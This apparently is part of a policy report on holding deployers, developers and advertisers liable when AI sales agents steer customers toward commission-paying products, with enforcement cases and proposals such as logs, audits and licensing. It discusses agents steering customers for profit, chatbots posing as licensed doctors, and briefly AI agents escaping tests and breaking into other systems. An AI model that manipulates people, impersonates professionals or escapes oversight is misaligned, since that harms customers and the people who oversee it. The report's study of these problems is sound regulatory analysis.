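When an advertiser sponsors an agent inside another company's chatbot, the evidence is split among the companies involved, and each can blame the others. The platform has the conversations, the developer knows what the training rewarded, and the advertiser knows its profit on each product. The CMA's approach helps by making the deployer answerable even for an agent that somebody else built. But the deployer may be a small business that rented the agent and cannot correct it.

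American regulators have become more reluctant to pursue developers. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce false reviews. According to Inside Privacy, the agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025, after the Trump administration told agencies to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair.

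That position is sensible for a writing tool that most people use honestly, but it would be a poor defence for a developer that rewarded a model for selling the bank's own fund, because the developer itself would have chosen the harmful incentive.

### Sanctions designed for people

A regulator can bar a dishonest adviser from the industry. But if it forced a bank to withdraw an AI agent, the bank could buy another model and train it on the same sales data, and the supplier could sell the withdrawn agent to a different bank. Customers can look up an adviser's history in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, but there is no equivalent for agents.

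Regulators have some substitutes. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. If an agent steers customers, deleting its model would achieve little if the bank kept the incentive that produced the steering. An order should therefore also cover the sales reward, and require the agent to pass a test with and without the commission before the bank relaunches it.

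### Getting the money back

A loss of $1,000 a year is too small for most people to take to court alone. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would cost that much after two and a half hours. Customers can share the cost in a class action, but many American consumer contracts forbid class actions and require private arbitration, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld such clauses since 2011. Chatbot operators often include these clauses in their terms.

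The bank's brokerage customers can still join a class action, because FINRA's rules stop a broker from using an arbitration clause to block one. Lawyers have also put pressure on companies that use these clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, since the company must pay a fee for each. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 claims. But this tactic works only when customers know they have lost something.

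An arbitration clause doesn't bind a regulator or attorney general, because neither agreed to it. The FCA can also order firms to compensate whole groups of customers. In October 2025 it proposed such a scheme for British car buyers whose lenders had paid dealers undisclosed or poorly disclosed commission. The scheme is a good model for compensating customers steered by an AI agent, since few of the car buyers could have discovered the commission themselves.

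Users of general-purpose chatbots would have no such route, although about 26% of UK consumers trust these tools for financial advice, according to Mills.

### Operators in another country

Consumer law often applies to foreign companies. British rules cover traders that direct their business at British customers, and the EU's AI Act applies to providers that offer systems in the EU, wherever they are based. But a fine is hard to collect from an operator with no local office, staff or bank account.

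Enforcers can pressure the businesses such an operator needs, including app stores and payment companies. British courts can also order third parties to restrict access to an unlawful website. These measures protect future customers, but past customers may never recover their money.

### How large a penalty would deter

Suppose steering moves 50,000 customers into the house fund, and each is worth an extra $1,000 a year to the bank. The yearly gain is

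50,000 × $1,000 = $50 million.

If the chance of being caught is 10%, a penalty deters the bank only if

0.10 × penalty > $50 million, so the penalty must exceed $500 million.

The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows how much steering goes undetected. If the bank steers customers for three years before anyone can catch it, it gains $150 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. The table shows how large a company must be before the maximum fine reaches $500 million.

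| Law | Maximum fine | Yearly turnover needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover | $5 billion |
| EU consumer law, for breaches across several countries | At least 4% of turnover in those countries | $12.5 billion in those countries |
| EU AI Act, for failing to disclose an AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About $16.7 billion |
| FTC Act, for a first deceptive practice | Usually no civil penalty | No turnover is enough |

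A fine at the UK's limit would deter a large bank in this example, but not a company with a turnover of $1 billion, which could be fined at most $100 million. The FCA has no fixed maximum fine for the firms it regulates. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order, which could reach $2.5 billion for 50,000 customers. But no FTC rule specifically forbids steering, and steered customers can't claim fixed damages as people can for unlawful robocalls.

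Catching more offenders can be as effective as raising the maximum penalty. If audits increased the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, a penalty just over $100 million would be enough.

### What enforcers have done so far

Most of the FTC's recent AI cases concern what companies said about AI products. DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and early 2026, against Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI. The Air AI case is the most relevant to AI salespeople because the company advertised a conversational system that would replace businesses' sales representatives with AI agents, according to DLA Piper (2025).

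The FTC (2025) sued Air AI over promises it made to the businesses buying its services, including that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. The case didn't examine what Air AI's agents told the people they called. Air AI settled in March 2026, accepting an $18 million judgment and a ban on marketing business opportunities. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports that the settlement suspends most of the judgment because the defendants can't pay. Everything-PR puts the amount they must pay at $50,000, or about 0.3% of the judgment.

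In August 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms settled for a total of $930,000 after the FTC (2026) accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The agency's case against Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, was about misleading claims over how much customers could borrow and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The refunds described in *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) show that a regulator can return money to many people with small losses. However, that case was about the company's marketing, not anything a chatbot had said to a customer.

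State cases come closer to addressing what an AI agent itself says. Pennsylvania's case rests on statements by Emilie, a Character.AI chatbot, although it was posing as a doctor and not selling an investment. Character.AI has pointed to disclaimers telling users that its characters are fictional, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*. If that defence succeeds, operators of general-purpose chatbots will have more reason to rely on disclaimers when their products give financial advice.

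Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) notes that nearly every state could bring a licensing case of this kind, and that attorneys general are also scrutinising AI tools that claim to replace financial advisers. In October several states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026). The same month the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but over safety, not selling, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

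In April 2025, the CMA gained the power to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court. It opened its first investigations under that power in November 2025, into eight companies' online pricing and sales practices. It doesn't appear to have announced a case about an AI agent's sales talk, so its guidance comparing AI agents to employees remains untested in such a case.

None of these cases concerns an agent that steered customers towards a product because the operator earned money from it. That may be partly because such agents are new, but we would also expect no such cases if the victims don't complain.

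### States and the federal government

New York now has a team that could bring such a case. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit in November 2026. It will mainly enforce the RAISE Act, which from 1 January requires developers of certain advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026) reports that the unit will also police chatbot operators and other businesses whose use of AI may break state law. Steering falls within that remit, but the unit will have to divide its attention between steering and other issues, including scams, child safety and cybersecurity.

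Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to limit what states can do about AI. The Senate rejected one attempt in 2025 by 99 to 1, and President Trump then asked Congress to try again, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed the renewed effort, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the administration has to challenge them in court or persuade Congress to override them, although StateScoop describes the order as a ban on enforcing them. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws, has been circulating since about June 2026.

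In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress in a letter to regulate AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) summarises their demands, which respond mainly to incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems. The letter isn't about sales, but two of its requests would affect them. The attorneys general want Congress to leave state laws in force and to let state officials enforce any new federal rules. The second request matters because a federal rule against steering would achieve little if the only agency allowed to enforce it stopped doing so.

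A federal override of state AI laws would probably leave in place general laws against deception and laws like the one Pennsylvania sued under, which was written for human impostors. It would be more likely to block newer laws that mention AI, such as Maine's rule on bots that pass for human.

State laws also face a challenge from the FTC. In July it proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with those laws, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports. A state that wanted customers to see both funds' fees could reduce this risk by requiring the app to display them as fixed text, which leaves the model's answer unchanged.

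### Proposals for closing the gaps

Company fines fall on shareholders, while a manager may keep the bonus. Making executives personally liable addresses this weakness, and Mills found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model in Britain's Senior Managers Regime. The regime can already hold executives responsible for technology that a bank buys from a supplier. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over poor oversight of a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. But the fine came five years after the migration, and Mills expects responsibility to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers.

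Strict liability would make deployers pay for harm without proof that they were careless. EU countries must introduce a version of this for defective products, including software, by 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as an excessive fee. A legislature that extended it to advice would have to define the loss narrowly, or customers would claim whenever the market fell. A workable measure would be the extra fee compared with an equivalent product, which is $1,000 in the first year for the house fund. The bank could avoid liability by showing that the customer saw the comparison and had a reason to pay more.

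Requiring companies to disclose logs would help prove violations and establish which company was responsible. Financial regulators can already demand records from the firms they authorise, so the main gain would come from extending this duty to chatbot operators and advertisers. Under the EU's new product rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company refuses an order to disclose evidence, and a similar presumption could enforce the duty to disclose logs. Customers should be able to get records of their own conversations, while a regulator or court could inspect the commission data and the chatbot's instructions in confidence to protect trade secrets.

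Licensing individual agents is harder to get right. American advisers must pass exams before they sell securities, and one in thirteen still ended up with a misconduct record. Those exams test knowledge, which language models already have. A licence would be more useful if it required the agent to give the same advice with and without a commission, and if it lapsed whenever the deployer changed the model, its instructions or the commission. Those conditions would be a heavy burden for an agent that recommends index funds. Customers might also take the licence as an endorsement. Licensing makes more sense for agents that recommend pension transfers or annuities.

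Mills proposes an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which AI tools would support the FCA's human supervisors by looking for patterns across the market that no single firm could see. If several banks bought the same model and it favoured expensive funds at all of them, each bank might consider its own results normal. The CMA already uses AI agents to look for possible breaches of consumer law, according to HSF Kramer. Mills's model is the most promising of the proposals because it could make detection more likely without waiting for a complaint. People would still have to check what the tools flagged, and the FCA would need access to conversations that companies outside its perimeter don't have to provide.

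### Whether AI agents are easier to police than people

An AI agent should be easier to police than a person in two ways. A bank can store every conversation its agent has, whereas much of what human advisers say to clients goes unrecorded. The bank can also correct every copy of the agent at once. A firm with 5,000 human advisers has to retrain or dismiss them one by one, and those it dismisses may soon be advising customers elsewhere.

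These advantages depend on the deployer keeping the records and wanting to fix the problem. A fault also affects every copy of the agent at once. In the deterrence example, steering brings the bank about $137,000 a day, so the bank has little reason to fix the problem quickly.

A correction by one company also doesn't fix other companies' bots. The month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reported on a similar test of other companion and role-playing services. Bots on five of these services gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. A regulator could put the same questions to every such service in an afternoon and repeat the test each week.
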